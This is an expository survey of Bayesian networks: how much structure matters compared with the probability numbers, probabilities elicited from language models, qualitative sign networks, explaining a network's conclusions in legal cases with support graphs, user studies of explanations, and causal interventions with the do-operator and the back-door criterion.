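In *Impact of Bayesian Network Model Structure*, Oniśko and Druzdzel learned six networks from medical data and then removed or reversed a growing share of the arrows. Removing half of them reduced accuracy by only a few percent, and reversing them made almost no difference. They concluded that the precise structure matters less than people believe.

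This conclusion is also too strong. After each change to the arrows, the researchers learned new probability tables from the data, which could offset some of the damage. The experiments on numerical errors included no such correction. Accuracy could also stay high in some of the networks even when the structure was poor. In one, a version with no arrows was right 78% of the time because it always chose the most common diagnosis.

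Errors in structure and errors in probabilities overlap, which makes it difficult to compare them fairly. Deleting the arrow from rain to wet pavement has the same effect as keeping it and entering the same probability of wet pavement whether or not it rains.

### Probabilities supplied by language models

Language models are a new source of rough probabilities. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) gave several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the structures of 80 published networks and asked them to fill in every probability table. The models' probabilities were closer to the published ones than random or uniform probabilities were.

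They also combined the models' estimates with data by treating each estimate as a number of imaginary cases:

p = (αq + c) / (α + n)

Here q is the model's estimate, c is the number of times the outcome occurred in n real cases, and α is the number of imaginary cases. If the model's estimate is 20%, the outcome occurred in three of five real cases, and α is 10, the combined probability is (2 + 3) / 15, or 33%. Adding the models' estimates improved the tables even when there was a lot of data, and better tables led to more accurate classifications.

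The published numbers are an imperfect standard, since some may be experts' guesses and the models may have seen some of the networks in training. For questions about diabetes, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a more reliable standard, a network whose tables come from a large health survey with at least 100 respondents for each combination of conditions.

Nafar and colleagues kept the published arrows, so their study doesn't compare structure with numbers either. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a method that varies the structure as well. It uses a language model's probabilities in two kinds of network, one that treats all the factors as independent given the outcome and one that represents dependencies between them. The method also smooths all of these probabilities, a common way to avoid zeros.

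## Qualitative probabilistic networks: plus and minus signs in place of numbers

The experiments on CPCS and Hepar II made the numbers in the tables less exact. Qualitative probabilistic networks, which Michael Wellman introduced in the 1980s, replace the numbers with signs. The sign on each arrow shows whether a higher value of the parent makes higher values of the child more likely (+) or less likely (−). The sprinkler network then needs five signs instead of 11 numbers.

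Wellman (2013) admits in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* that conclusions drawn from signs are "much weaker" than those drawn from full probability tables. They can still eliminate obviously inferior plans and show where a decision involves a trade-off. Wellman developed the theory in *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990).

### What a sign means

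For two-valued variables, A has a positive influence on B if

P(b | a, x) − P(b | not a, x) ≥ 0

for every combination x of values of B's other parents. The influence is negative if the difference is never above zero, and zero if it is always zero. If it is positive for some combinations and negative for others, or if nobody knows, the arrow gets a question mark.

To put a plus on the arrow from rain to wet pavement, an expert has to judge only that rain never makes wet pavement less likely, whether the sprinkler is on or off. The season has no natural high value, so let "dry" count as true. A dry season makes the sprinkler more likely and rain less likely, which gives:

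| Arrow | Sign |
|---|---|
| Season → sprinkler | + |
| Season → rain | − |
| Sprinkler → wet | + |
| Rain → wet | + |
| Wet → slippery | + |

Signs along a path multiply. In a chain a → b → c,

P(c | a) − P(c | not a) = [P(c | b) − P(c | not b)] × [P(b | a) − P(b | not a)]

so two minuses make a plus, as in ordinary multiplication. If two variables are connected by several paths, the signs of the paths add.

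| Multiply | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **−** | − | + | 0 | ? |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **?** | ? | ? | 0 | ? |

| Add | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | ? | + | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **0** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Multiplying definite signs always gives a definite sign, but adding a plus and a minus gives a question mark, because the sign of the sum depends on which influence is larger.

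### Passing signs through the network

Wellman's original method answered one question at a time by reversing arrows and removing variables. Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, replaced it with an algorithm that leaves the network intact and finds the effect of an observation on every variable:

1. Give every variable the sign 0. Then give the newly observed variable a plus if it is true or a minus if it is false.
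2. From that variable, send each neighbour a message, which is the variable's own sign multiplied by the sign on the arrow between them. Messages may travel against the arrows but may not pass through a blocked variable.
3. Add the message to the neighbour's current sign.
4. Let the neighbour send messages in the same way, but only to variables that this chain of messages hasn't visited and whose signs would change.

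A variable's sign can change at most twice, first from 0 to another sign and then from a plus or minus to a question mark, so the algorithm always stops. Renooij, van der Gaag and Parsons, in *Context-specific Sign-propagation in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, say its running time is proportional to the number of arrows. Liu and Wellman (2013; originally 1998), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, say it is quadratic. Either running time is far shorter than the worst case for exact numerical calculation.

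Suppose we learn that the season is dry. The sprinkler is then more likely to be on (a plus), and rain is less likely (a minus). Since either one can wet the pavement, the opposite signs combine into a question mark, which means the signs alone can't tell us whether wet pavement is more or less likely. Slipperiness depends on wet pavement, so its sign is also a question mark.

The question mark is the right answer because the same five signs fit numbers that give different results. In the earlier example, the numbers cancelled, so the season made no difference to wetness. Raising or lowering the sprinkler probability slightly would give the season an effect in one direction or the other.

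### Finding the pavement wet

Now suppose we don't know the season and find the pavement wet. The algorithm gives both rain and the sprinkler a question mark rather than a plus. Wetness is direct evidence of rain, but it is also evidence that the sprinkler was on, hence that the season is dry, and hence that it didn't rain. If rain rarely wetted this pavement and the sprinkler nearly always did, the evidence against rain could outweigh the evidence for it.

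Knowing the season blocks the indirect path, so the sprinkler and rain both get a plus. Without that observation, we would need numbers to resolve the ambiguity.

The next question is whether learning that it rained then makes the sprinkler less likely. The signs on the arrows can't settle this, so the network needs a further sign for how the two causes interact. Once we have seen the wet pavement, the odds that the sprinkler was on are its earlier odds multiplied by one of two ratios:

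- If it rained: P(wet | both) / P(wet | rain only)
- If it didn't: P(wet | sprinkler only) / P(wet | neither)

Learning of rain lowers belief in the sprinkler if the first ratio is smaller, or equivalently if

P(wet | both) × P(wet | neither) < P(wet | sprinkler only) × P(wet | rain only)

Rain and the sprinkler have a negative product synergy if the probability of wet pavement with both causes, times the probability with neither, is less than the product of the probabilities with each cause alone. (The formal definition also allows equality, which means no effect.) Suppose the pavement gets wet with probability 0.99 if both causes are present, 0.9 with the sprinkler only, 0.8 with rain only and 0.05 with neither. The first product is about 0.05 and the second is 0.72, so rain explains the sprinkler away. This holds even if we don't know the season, because rain is also evidence of the rainy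 season, when people use the sprinkler less.

The synergy can also have the opposite sign. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel 2013; originally 1991) gives the example of a fire that needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. After someone sees smoke, finding flammable material makes a source of ignition more likely. Both arrows into fire are positive, as are both arrows into wet pavement, so an expert has to judge the synergy separately.

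A third cause can complicate this judgement. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013; originally 1993), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, found that explaining away can hold whether the third cause is present or absent, and yet fail when nobody knows which. The table applies their numbers to the pavement, with a neighbour who washes a car on half of all days:

| Chance of wet pavement | Car washed | Car not washed | Not known |
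|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler and rain | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Only one of them | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Both × neither | 0.594 | 0 | 0.297 |
| Sprinkler only × rain only | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

In the first two columns, rain makes the sprinkler less likely. In the last column, rain makes the sprinkler more likely. This is because either cause alone is weak, so wet pavement without car washing suggests that both were present. Druzdzel and Henrion therefore strengthened the definition so that the sign holds whatever the probability of the third cause. They proved that the noisy-OR always meets the stronger condition.

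If we know only that the pavement is slippery, another sign matters as well. Two causes have a positive additive synergy if

P(wet | both) + P(wet | neither) ≥ P(wet | sprinkler only) + P(wet | rain only)

and a negative one if the inequality is reversed. With the four probabilities above, the sums are 1.04 and 1.7, so the additive synergy is negative. As Druzdzel and Henrion prove, when the two synergies have the same sign, positive indirect evidence links the causes with that sign too. Slippery pavement therefore lets rain explain the sprinkler away, just as wet pavement does. If the synergies had opposite signs, weak evidence of wetness could link the causes in one direction and strong evidence in the other.

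### An error with more than two values

The algorithm relies on an influence having the same sign in both directions, which is true for two-valued variables. For variables with more values, a plus means that raising the parent never lowers the chance that the child exceeds any given level, and this property doesn't always hold in reverse. Carter (2022), in *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks*, showed that researchers had overlooked the problem for about thirty years.

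One of Carter's examples concerns a temperature probe on a space shuttle's engine, which Druzdzel and Henrion had used to demonstrate their algorithm. The true temperature lies between 0 and 10, and the probe is normally exact but occasionally fails and gives a random reading between 5 and 10. Higher temperatures make higher readings more likely, so the link from temperature to reading has a plus sign. But a reading of 4.5 means the temperature is certainly above 4, while a reading of 6 leaves a small chance that it is below 4. A higher reading can therefore make a temperature above 4 less likely, so the plus sign doesn't hold from reading to temperature. The algorithm had relied on this reversed plus sign to draw conclusions about a leaking tank, so those conclusions were unjustified too.

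Carter traces the mistake to confusion with a stronger condition that works in both directions. An expert could instead assess that condition, which requires a harder judgement, or lose some detail by reducing each variable to two values, such as a temperature above or below a critical level.

### Why question marks spread

In the tables above, a question mark stays a question mark when added to anything or multiplied by anything but zero. One unresolved trade-off therefore affects every variable that depends on it. In the chain of 20 diamonds described earlier, if the two sides of a single diamond have opposite signs, the first variable's influence is ambiguous for every variable from the end of that diamond onward.

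Larger networks also tend to have more paths between variables, and the answer is definite only if all of them have the same sign. If each path were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, two paths would have the same sign half the time and five paths only one time in 16.

The signs can also give a question mark when the numbers give a clear answer. Renooij and colleagues use an invented medical network in which antibiotics cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, but also disturb the gut bacteria, which causes diarrhoea too. The signs on the two paths conflict, so the combined effect is a question mark. With the network's probabilities, diarrhoea affects about 9% of patients who take antibiotics and 35% of those who don't.

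### Repairing the trade-offs

One way to resolve such a trade-off is to distinguish strong influences from weak ones. In *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, Renooij and van der Gaag (2013; originally 1999) do this with a cut-off, δ. A strong influence changes the child's probability by at least δ whatever the other parents' values, and a weak one by at most δ. Suppose the cut-off is 0.3, both influences on the path through typhoid are strong, and both on the path through gut bacteria are weak. The first path then lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least δ², or 0.09, and the second raises it by at most 0.09, so the net effect of antibiotics is negative.

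Experts can sort influences into strong and weak without naming a cut-off, but every strong influence must be at least as strong as every weak one. Some comparisons remain impossible. For example, two strong influences in a row guarantee a change of only 0.09, which may be smaller than the change from a single weak influence. Reversing an arrow preserves its sign, but its strength is then unknown unless the expert assesses the reverse direction too. Renooij and van der Gaag (2006), in *Enhanced Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Resolving Trade-offs*, expect experts to find the distinction intuitive, though the algorithm needs more bookkeeping.

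A second repair is to attach conditions to the signs. In another example by Renooij and colleagues, surgery for cancer of the oesophagus can remove the tumour but can also cause a dangerous lung complication, so its effect on survival is ambiguous. An expert who knows that only smokers get the complication can give the arrow from surgery to complication a zero for non-smokers, which leaves only the beneficial path. In their invented numbers, surgery raises a non-smoker's chance of surviving a year from 50% to 70%. The same numbers imply that it lowers a smoker's chance to 24%, so no single sign is correct for both groups.

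The drawback is that experts must judge more cases. If an influence depends on two other variables with two values each, there are nine possible contexts, counting those in which one or both variables are unknown. Experts don't have to judge all nine, because an algorithm can derive the sign for a detailed context from the signs for broader ones. In one example, four signs determine the other five.

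Liu and Wellman use numbers only where signs alone give an ambiguous answer. Their program finds where a question mark arises, removes a nearby variable by exact calculation, works out the signs of the new arrows and tries again. They tested it on random networks of ten variables, with 10,000 networks in each of four settings. The program had to remove 70% as many variables as a full calculation would in the sparsest setting, and 86% as many in the densest.

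These savings are modest, and because the method needs complete probability tables, it can save computing time but not an expert's time. Liu and Wellman also prove that resolving trade-offs is NP-hard. Any network that contains a two-valued variable Y can be extended with variables D and T, where T is certain if D is true and Y is false, has probability ε if D is false and Y is true, and is impossible otherwise. D then makes T more likely exactly when P(Y) is below 1 / (1 + ε). A fast method for resolving trade-offs, run with different values of ε, could therefore approximate any P(Y) above one half, and a similar construction covers the rest. Resolving trade-offs is thus at least as hard as approximating any probability in any network, which is NP-hard.

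### Using signs to help estimate the numbers

Liu and Wellman suggest that qualitative methods have had little practical use because a domain may always include some question that needs more precision than signs provide. Anyone who prepares full probability tables as a fallback for such questions might as well use them for everything.

Renooij and colleagues propose using signs when building an ordinary network. Experts give signs more readily than probabilities, and a program can use them to check the diagram's behaviour before anyone assesses a number. The signs can then constrain the probabilities. Signs are useful because, as van der Gaag and Renooij note, even large data sets usually contain too little reliable information to build a network of general shape without experts.

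For example, suppose that hospital records cover ten operations, with complications in one of four smokers and two of six non-smokers. These rates, 25% and 33%, would suggest that smoking is protective. If an expert has put a plus on the arrow from smoking to complications, the best-fitting estimates consistent with that sign are 30% for both groups. If the smokers' rate had been higher in the records, the sign would not have changed the estimates. Signs therefore help most when data are so scarce that chance can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. But a mistaken sign would keep the two estimates equal no matter how many records were added.

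### Other scales of belief

Darwiche (1993), in *A Symbolic Generalization of Probability Theory*, asked whether degrees of belief have to be probabilities. The question came from work on a program for monitoring patients in intensive care. When Darwiche asked the medical expert for probabilities, the expert often replied, "I don't have these numbers".

Darwiche showed that a belief network needs only a scale of support with two suitable operations. One combines the support for alternatives that exclude each other. The other updates the support for a statement after an observation, by adjusting the support for the statement and the observation together in light of the support for the observation alone. Several scales qualify:

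| Scale | Degrees | Combining alternatives | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 to 1 | Add | Divide |
| Possibility | 0 to 1 | Take the larger | Divide |
| Impossibility | 0, 1, 2, ..., ∞ | Take the smaller | Subtract |
| Logic | Possible or impossible | Possible if either is | Leave unchanged |

The impossibility scale is a variant of one by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Zero means that nothing counts against a statement, and infinity means that it is impossible. In a network, the degrees from the separate tables are added, whereas probabilities would be multiplied.

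To try it on the sprinkler network, suppose that the season is dry. Give "sprinkler off" a degree of 1, rain a degree of 2, and their opposites 0. If the pavement is wet exactly when the sprinkler is on or it rains, there are four possible states:

| Sprinkler | Rain | Pavement | Impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | No | Wet | 0 |
| Off | No | Dry | 1 |
| On | Yes | Wet | 2 |
| Off | Yes | Wet | 3 |

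At first, the least impossible state with the sprinkler off has degree 1, so we believe with strength 1 that it is on. Seeing wet pavement eliminates the second row, and the strength rises to 3. If we then learn that it rained, only the last two rows remain. Subtracting 2 from their degrees leaves 0 and 1, so the strength falls back to 1, an instance of explaining away that the diagram produces without any probabilities.

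The logical scale is too coarse for this. All four states are possible at first, and after we see wet pavement and learn of rain, the sprinkler may still be on or off. Using logic, we can conclude only that if the pavement is wet and it didn't rain, the sprinkler must have been on.

Impossibility degrees are still numbers, but an expert only has to choose among a few whole numbers. Darwiche also developed objection calculus, a scale whose degrees are logical sentences describing objections to a belief, and applied it to diagnosing faults in digital circuits.

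## Explaining a network's conclusion in a criminal case

A court should not rely on a probability from a belief network unless it can follow how the evidence led to that probability. Van der Gaag and Renooij distinguish three things one can explain: the network's variables and arrows, the evidence (by finding the most likely state of everything unobserved), and the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks* (Timmer, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) explains the reasoning by turning it into arguments of the kind lawyers use. The method starts from the arrows alone and brings in the evidence and probabilities later.

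Their main example is an invented case with five yes-or-no variables:

- Motive → crime: 5% of suspects have a motive. A suspect with a motive committed the crime with probability 50%, and one without a motive with probability 1%.
- Motive → report: a psychologist reports a motive for 60% of suspects who have one and 10% of those who don't.
- Crime → DNA match ← twin: the suspect's DNA is certain to match if the suspect committed the crime or has an identical twin, as 1% do. Otherwise it matches with probability one in a million.

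Before any evidence, the probability that the suspect committed the crime is 3.5%. If the psychologist reports a motive and the DNA matches, it rises to 94%.

### Building the support graph from the arrows

A support graph shows every route by which evidence could bear on a chosen conclusion. To build one:

1. Start with the conclusion, here the crime.
2. Add its possible supporters, which are its parents, its children and its children's other parents (its Markov blanket).
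3. Add supporters to each new variable in the same way, but never reuse a variable that is already on the same branch.
4. After a step to a child, don't continue to that child's other parents. After a step to a child's other parent, don't continue to the child. (These two restrictions concern colliders whose parents have no arrow between them.)
5. Stop when there is nothing left to add.

The crime gets three supporters: motive, DNA match and twin. Motive gets one of its own, the report. The result is:

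- report → motive → crime
- DNA match → crime
- twin → crime

Once the DNA has matched, the suspect having a twin is evidence of innocence, because the twin offers another explanation for the match. Someone who reasoned that a twin makes a match more likely, and a match makes guilt more likely, would wrongly conclude that having a twin is evidence of guilt. The restrictions in step 4 prevent this mistake. The support graph links twin directly to crime, and the probabilities determine the direction of the effect.

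Since the support graph doesn't depend on the evidence, a program can build it once and reuse it as the case develops. Timmer and colleagues also prove that two diagrams with the same independences give the same support graph. For example, reversing the arrow between motive and report leaves the support graph unchanged. This helps readers who would otherwise attach too much meaning to the direction of a single arrow.

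If the network has only one path between any two variables, each variable appears once in the support graph. In a network with loops, a variable can appear several times, and in the worst case the graph grows exponentially.

### Turning the graph into arguments

Suppose the court has the report and the DNA match. The program removes everything behind an observed variable, and every unobserved variable with no evidence behind it. This removes the variable "twin" and leaves two steps, one from the report to the motive and one from the motive and the match to the crime.

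The program then measures the strength of each step. One measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. For the motive, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. For the crime, the report and the match together give a ratio of about 409. Each step also has a counterpart with the opposite conclusion, such as "the report shows that there was no motive". The program rejects the weaker of the two, along with any argument built on it.

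In the surviving argument, the report supports a motive, and the motive and the match support guilt. Lawyers usually put the reasons for and against a conclusion into separate arguments, but here a single argument contains both. Timmer and colleagues take its conclusion to hold "because or despite" the premises. For example, one may conclude that a suspect was at the scene because of a DNA match and despite a witness who places them elsewhere.

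The program can also measure strength by the final odds, which show what to believe after taking the evidence into account. This measure can disagree with the likelihood ratio, which shows the direction in which the evidence shifts belief. If the report were the only evidence, the likelihood ratio would favour a motive by six to one, but the probability of a motive would be only 24%.

Timmer and colleagues also applied the method to a network of 11 variables for a real civil case about a car crash. The passenger claimed that the driver had been speeding and lost control. The driver claimed that the passenger, who was drunk, had pulled the handbrake. By itself, the evidence that the car skidded would multiply the odds of a loss of control by about ten. The handbrake evidence explains most of this away and reduces the factor to 1.25. The tyre marks after the bend suggest slowing, which favours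 the driver by a factor of 3.5. Together, the evidence favours the driver by a factor of 3.5 / 1.25, or 2.8.

(The published diagram of final odds labels the skid and the pulled handbrake as false. The probability tables make both very likely, and the text itself treats the skid as certain.)

The final odds against speeding are about 280,000 to 1, but almost all of this comes from a table entry that puts the initial chance of speeding at one in 100,000. The passenger's lawyer would surely dispute that number. It isn't evidence, so it doesn't appear in the support graph, and a reader of the argument could easily miss it.

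### What an explanation can safely leave out

Suppose the court knows for certain that the suspect had a motive. The program then leaves the psychologist's report out of its explanation. Every path from the report to the crime runs through the motive, so by d-separation the report cannot have affected the conclusion, whatever probabilities the tables contain. A defence lawyer who suspects that the explanation omits something important can check this on the diagram without arithmetic.

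That guarantee doesn't cover the twin, because a DNA match connects the twin and the crime in the network. The program omits the twin only because nobody has looked for one. Yet the match multiplies the odds of guilt by only 100, rather than a million, because there might be a twin. Finding one would lower the probability of guilt from 94% to 13%, while ruling one out would raise the odds of guilt to over 140,000 to 1.

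The twin is a nuisance node. Lin and Druzdzel note that leaving such nodes out of an explanation assumes that only the active paths from the evidence to the conclusion matter. That assumption is too generous for a court. An explanation should also list the unobserved variables still connected to the conclusion, since they are the ones worth investigating.

The method can also include irrelevant premises. If investigators found a twin before anyone tested the DNA, the twin would have no bearing on guilt, because the collider between them would be unobserved. Timmer and colleagues expect the strength calculation to reveal irrelevant premises like this. But the calculation measures all the reasons for a conclusion together, so if the court also had the psychologist's report, the twin would stay in the argument despite adding no support. Checking each premise separately with d-separation would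 remove it.

### Earlier methods

Suermondt's INSITE, from 1992, identifies the findings that most influence a conclusion and the paths that carry their influence. *A framework to explain Bayesian models* describes it as an early way to select the most important paths, one that later researchers refined. Leaving a finding out is a simple way to see its influence. Without the DNA match, the probability of guilt would be 13%, and without the report it would be 78%, so an explanation should mention the match first.

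In their 1989 paper *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, Sember and Zukerman (2013) explain the belief in one variable at a time, for readers who find a result surprising. They describe the support from the variable's causes and the support from its effects separately, then explain how the two combine. In the criminal case, the evidence about motive puts the odds of guilt at about 1 to 7. The DNA match multiplies them by 100, which gives about 15 to 1.

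Henrion and Druzdzel proposed two kinds of explanation based on how people reason. One describes sign propagation in words, for example by saying that the report makes a motive more likely, which makes it more likely that the suspect committed the crime. This explanation needs no probabilities, but it describes the report and the match in the same way, even though the report multiplies the odds of guilt by four and the match multiplies them by 100.

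Their other proposal is to compare the few most probable stories that account for the evidence. With the report and the match, the stories are:

| Story | Probability |
|---|---|
| The suspect did it and has no twin | 92.7% |
| The suspect didn't do it but has a twin | 6.4% |
| The suspect did it and also has a twin | 0.9% |
| The suspect didn't do it, has no twin, and the DNA matched by chance | Under 0.001% |

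The stories seem better than the argument in this case because they include the twin, whom the argument leaves out. They would be harder to use in the car crash case, where five unobserved variables can combine in 32 ways.

All these methods take their outline from the arrows, but they differ in what they need from the numbers:

| Method | What the arrows supply | What the numbers supply |
|---|---|---|
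| INSITE | The active paths from each finding to the conclusion | Which findings and paths are worth mentioning |
| Signs in words | Which variables to mention, and in what order | Nothing, if an expert gives the signs directly |
| Stories | The order of events in each story | Which stories are probable |
| Support graphs | Which variables can support which others | Which conclusion wins at each step, and by how much |

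### Whether readers understand the explanations

Readers can misunderstand an explanation even when it is faithful to the network. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues tested this on 124 people in the UK in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (2025). Most of the participants had little or no experience of belief networks. After a tutorial, they answered questions about two small networks, one of which concerned an invented skin condition that might come from visiting a beach or using a sunscreen. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive explanations in words, as a coloured and animated diagram, in both forms, or not at all.

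A typical explanation covered two paths. Learning that someone used the sunscreen makes it more likely that they visited the beach, which raises the probability of the condition by 32 percentage points. The direct path from sunscreen to the condition lowers that probability by 4 points, so it rises by 28 points overall.

The table shows how many times higher the odds of a correct answer were with each kind of explanation than with none:

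| Question | Words | Diagram | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a finding matter? | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How do findings with a common effect interact? | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| What does each path contribute? | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

These are large gains, but participants could read the answers to such questions almost directly from the explanations. On other questions, participants had to use what they had learned about a path to reason about a new finding, and Nyberg and colleagues detected no benefit from any kind of explanation.

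Colliders were also a problem, with the smallest gains on questions about common effects, even though the researchers had written the explanations by hand and included what would happen if one of the findings were unknown. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín left explaining away out of their tutorial because they thought it might be too difficult.

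Their 2025 study also had 124 participants. Each saw a network's prediction about a car insurance case, first without an explanation and then with one, and rated both. Many people found the prediction justified even without an explanation, but their ratings of understanding and trust rose significantly with one. These ratings are weaker evidence than test scores, because people can feel that they understand something when they don't, and because everyone had already thought about the case once before seeing the explanation.

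Explanations can also become too long. Nyberg and colleagues describe every arrow on every path, and they accept that this suits only small networks. In the chain of 20 diamonds described earlier, a full explanation would have to cover over a million paths. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) partly solves this with an algorithm that merges paths whose effects depend on one another. The result is a list of separate arguments, each with a strength, so a writer can stop after the strongest few. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) develops this approach. Babakov and colleagues, who used it in their own study, report that 25 people with backgrounds in computing and engineering had found it more helpful than an earlier method.

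Readers seem to want less text. In the survey reported in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), most participants did best with a picture and a few precise words. Most also found stories the easiest of the four methods to understand, though the survey's example came from work on stories and may have favoured them. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (2026) compares a story with a direct description of the same causal graph and numbers in a controlled study of 240 people, and reports that the effect of the story varied between tasks.

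### Language models as narrators

Older programs fill in templates, which makes their prose stiff and repetitive. Language models write more naturally and can answer follow-up questions. In 2026, Keppens, in *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, tested whether GPT-5.4 could explain the value of a piece of evidence in four legal networks. The model received the complete network and had to do the calculation itself, 100 times for each network:

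| Network | Variables | Correct likelihood ratio | Wrong answers in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace passed from suspect to victim | 4 | 37.06 | None, apart from rounding |
| Chemical traces after a fire | 8 | 1.006 | None, apart from rounding |
| Traces passed in both directions | 14 | 18.07 | Nearly half |
| Previous offences found after an acquittal | 5 | 0.66 | 4 |

In the network with traces in both directions, investigators have already found the victim's traces on the suspect, and the question is how much finding the suspect's traces on the victim adds to the evidence. The wrong answers were around 390, which is the correct value if one ignores the earlier discovery. A jury that heard this figure would think the new evidence was more than 20 times as strong as it is.

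The model also gave a made-up justification, writing that once we know whether the suspect is guilty, the earlier discovery has no bearing on the new one. This is nearly true if the suspect is guilty, since the network then makes contact with the victim certain. If the suspect is innocent, the earlier discovery suggests that the suspect and victim met anyway, which raises the chance of the new traces from roughly 0.2% to 4.4%. A d-separation test could have flagged the claim immediately, because an active path connects the two discoveries through contact.

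When Keppens supplied the exact probabilities and told the model not to recalculate them, the likelihood ratio was correct in every run. The explanations also became shorter, but they still averaged between 387 and 646 words in the three networks where Keppens measured length. Keppens judged the wording from selected examples and did not count misleading sentences, so the perfect score applies only to the numbers. In one encouraging example, Keppens suggested to the model that a ratio of 18 made the suspect 18 times more likely to be guilty, and it correctly replied that the evidence, not guilt, was 18 times more likely.

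In the acquittal network, a juror learns after a "not guilty" verdict that the defendant has previous offences, and this makes guilt less likely. Given only the exact probabilities, the model's summary restated that previous offences were more probable for an innocent defendant (17%) than for a guilty one (11%), but did not explain why. Keppens then added some of the intermediate results that pass between neighbouring variables during the calculation. With these, the model often explained that police usually charge a guilty person because of hard evidence, whereas if the defendant is innocent, previous offences help to explain why there was a charge.

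## Smoking, tar and lung cancer: what a causal diagram says about actions

So far, the questions have been about what to believe after observing something. People also want to know what would happen if they acted, for example whether giving up smoking makes lung cancer less likely. Comparing smokers with non-smokers may not answer this, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Making people smoke for an experiment would be unethical. With a causal diagram, we can sometimes calculate the result of such an experiment from records of what people chose to do.

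### Seeing the sprinkler on and switching it on

Suppose that half of all days fall in the dry season. As in the earlier example, the sprinkler is on with probability 0.8 in the dry season and 0.2 in the rainy season, while rain has probability 0.2 in the dry season and 0.8 in the rainy season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, so the probability of rain falls from 50% to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If they instead switch the sprinkler on by hand, they learn nothing about the season, and the probability of rain stays at 50%.

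The do-operator marks this difference. P(rain | sprinkler on) is the probability of rain after seeing the sprinkler on, and P(rain | do(sprinkler on)) is the probability after switching it on. To calculate the second, one cuts every arrow into the sprinkler, fixes its value and leaves the rest of the network alone. As Pearl shows, the sprinkler's own factor then drops out of the product formula:

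P(season, rain, wet, slippery | do(sprinkler on)) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler on, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

This requires a stronger reading of the arrows than d-separation does. Each table must describe a mechanism that stays the same when someone interferes with a different variable. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) writes each mechanism as an equation for the variable's value, much as Zhang and colleagues do in their account of d-separation. Setting a variable means replacing its equation with a constant.

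Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, used the proof checker Lean to prove that replacing equations with constants removes exactly the dependencies that cutting the arrows removes. This can fail if the diagram contains an arrow for an influence that doesn't exist, because that arrow may survive the cutting. Makhija also proved that setting a variable can't change an outcome unless a path of forward arrows leads from the variable to the outcome, so hosing down the pavement, for example, can't make it rain.

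### Diagrams that agree about evidence but not about actions

Suppose someone mistakenly reverses the arrow from season to sprinkler. The new diagram implies the same independences and, with suitable tables, gives the same joint distribution, so it gives the right answer to every question about evidence. But no arrow now enters the sprinkler, so there is none to cut when we model switching it on, and the network wrongly implies that this action lowers the probability of rain to 32%.

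Verma and Pearl proved around 1990 that two diagrams imply the same independences exactly when they meet two conditions:

1. They have arrows between the same pairs of variables, in either direction.
2. They have the same colliders among those where no arrow joins the two parents.

In the sprinkler network, wet is the only collider of this kind. Three diagrams meet both conditions: the original, the one that reverses the arrow from season to sprinkler, and the one that reverses the arrow from season to rain. (Reversing both would make season a new collider.) The arrows into wet and slippery are the same in all three diagrams, so even unlimited observations could settle the direction of only these three arrows out of five. The direction of the other two has to come from outside knowledge, such as the fact that sprinklers don't change the seasons.

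### The back-door criterion

Suppose the pavement is wet exactly when the sprinkler is on or it rains, and a gardener wants to know how often it would be wet if the sprinkler were always off. The pavement is wet on 68% of the days when the sprinkler happens to be off, but this figure is too high an answer because most of those days fall in the rainy season. The bias comes from the path sprinkler ← season → rain → wet, called a back-door path because it begins with an arrow into the sprinkler.

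A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if:

1. Z contains no descendant of X.
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X.

The effect is then

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) P(z)

Season meets both conditions, so the gardener can take the rate of wet pavement in each season with the sprinkler off and average the two, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50%. Rain also meets them. With the sprinkler off, the pavement is wet exactly when it rains, which is on half of all days, so the answer is again 50%. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell point out in *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016) that such answers must agree if the diagram is right, so a disagreement in the data would refute the diagram.

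Under the criterion, researchers don't always need to measure a common cause. In one of the textbook's examples, social and economic status affects whether patients take a drug, and it affects their recovery only through their weight. A study that recorded weight but not status can still estimate the drug's effect, because adjusting for weight blocks the path from status to recovery.

Adjusting for more variables is not always safer. If a variable is a collider on a back-door path, adjusting for it can open the path and create bias.

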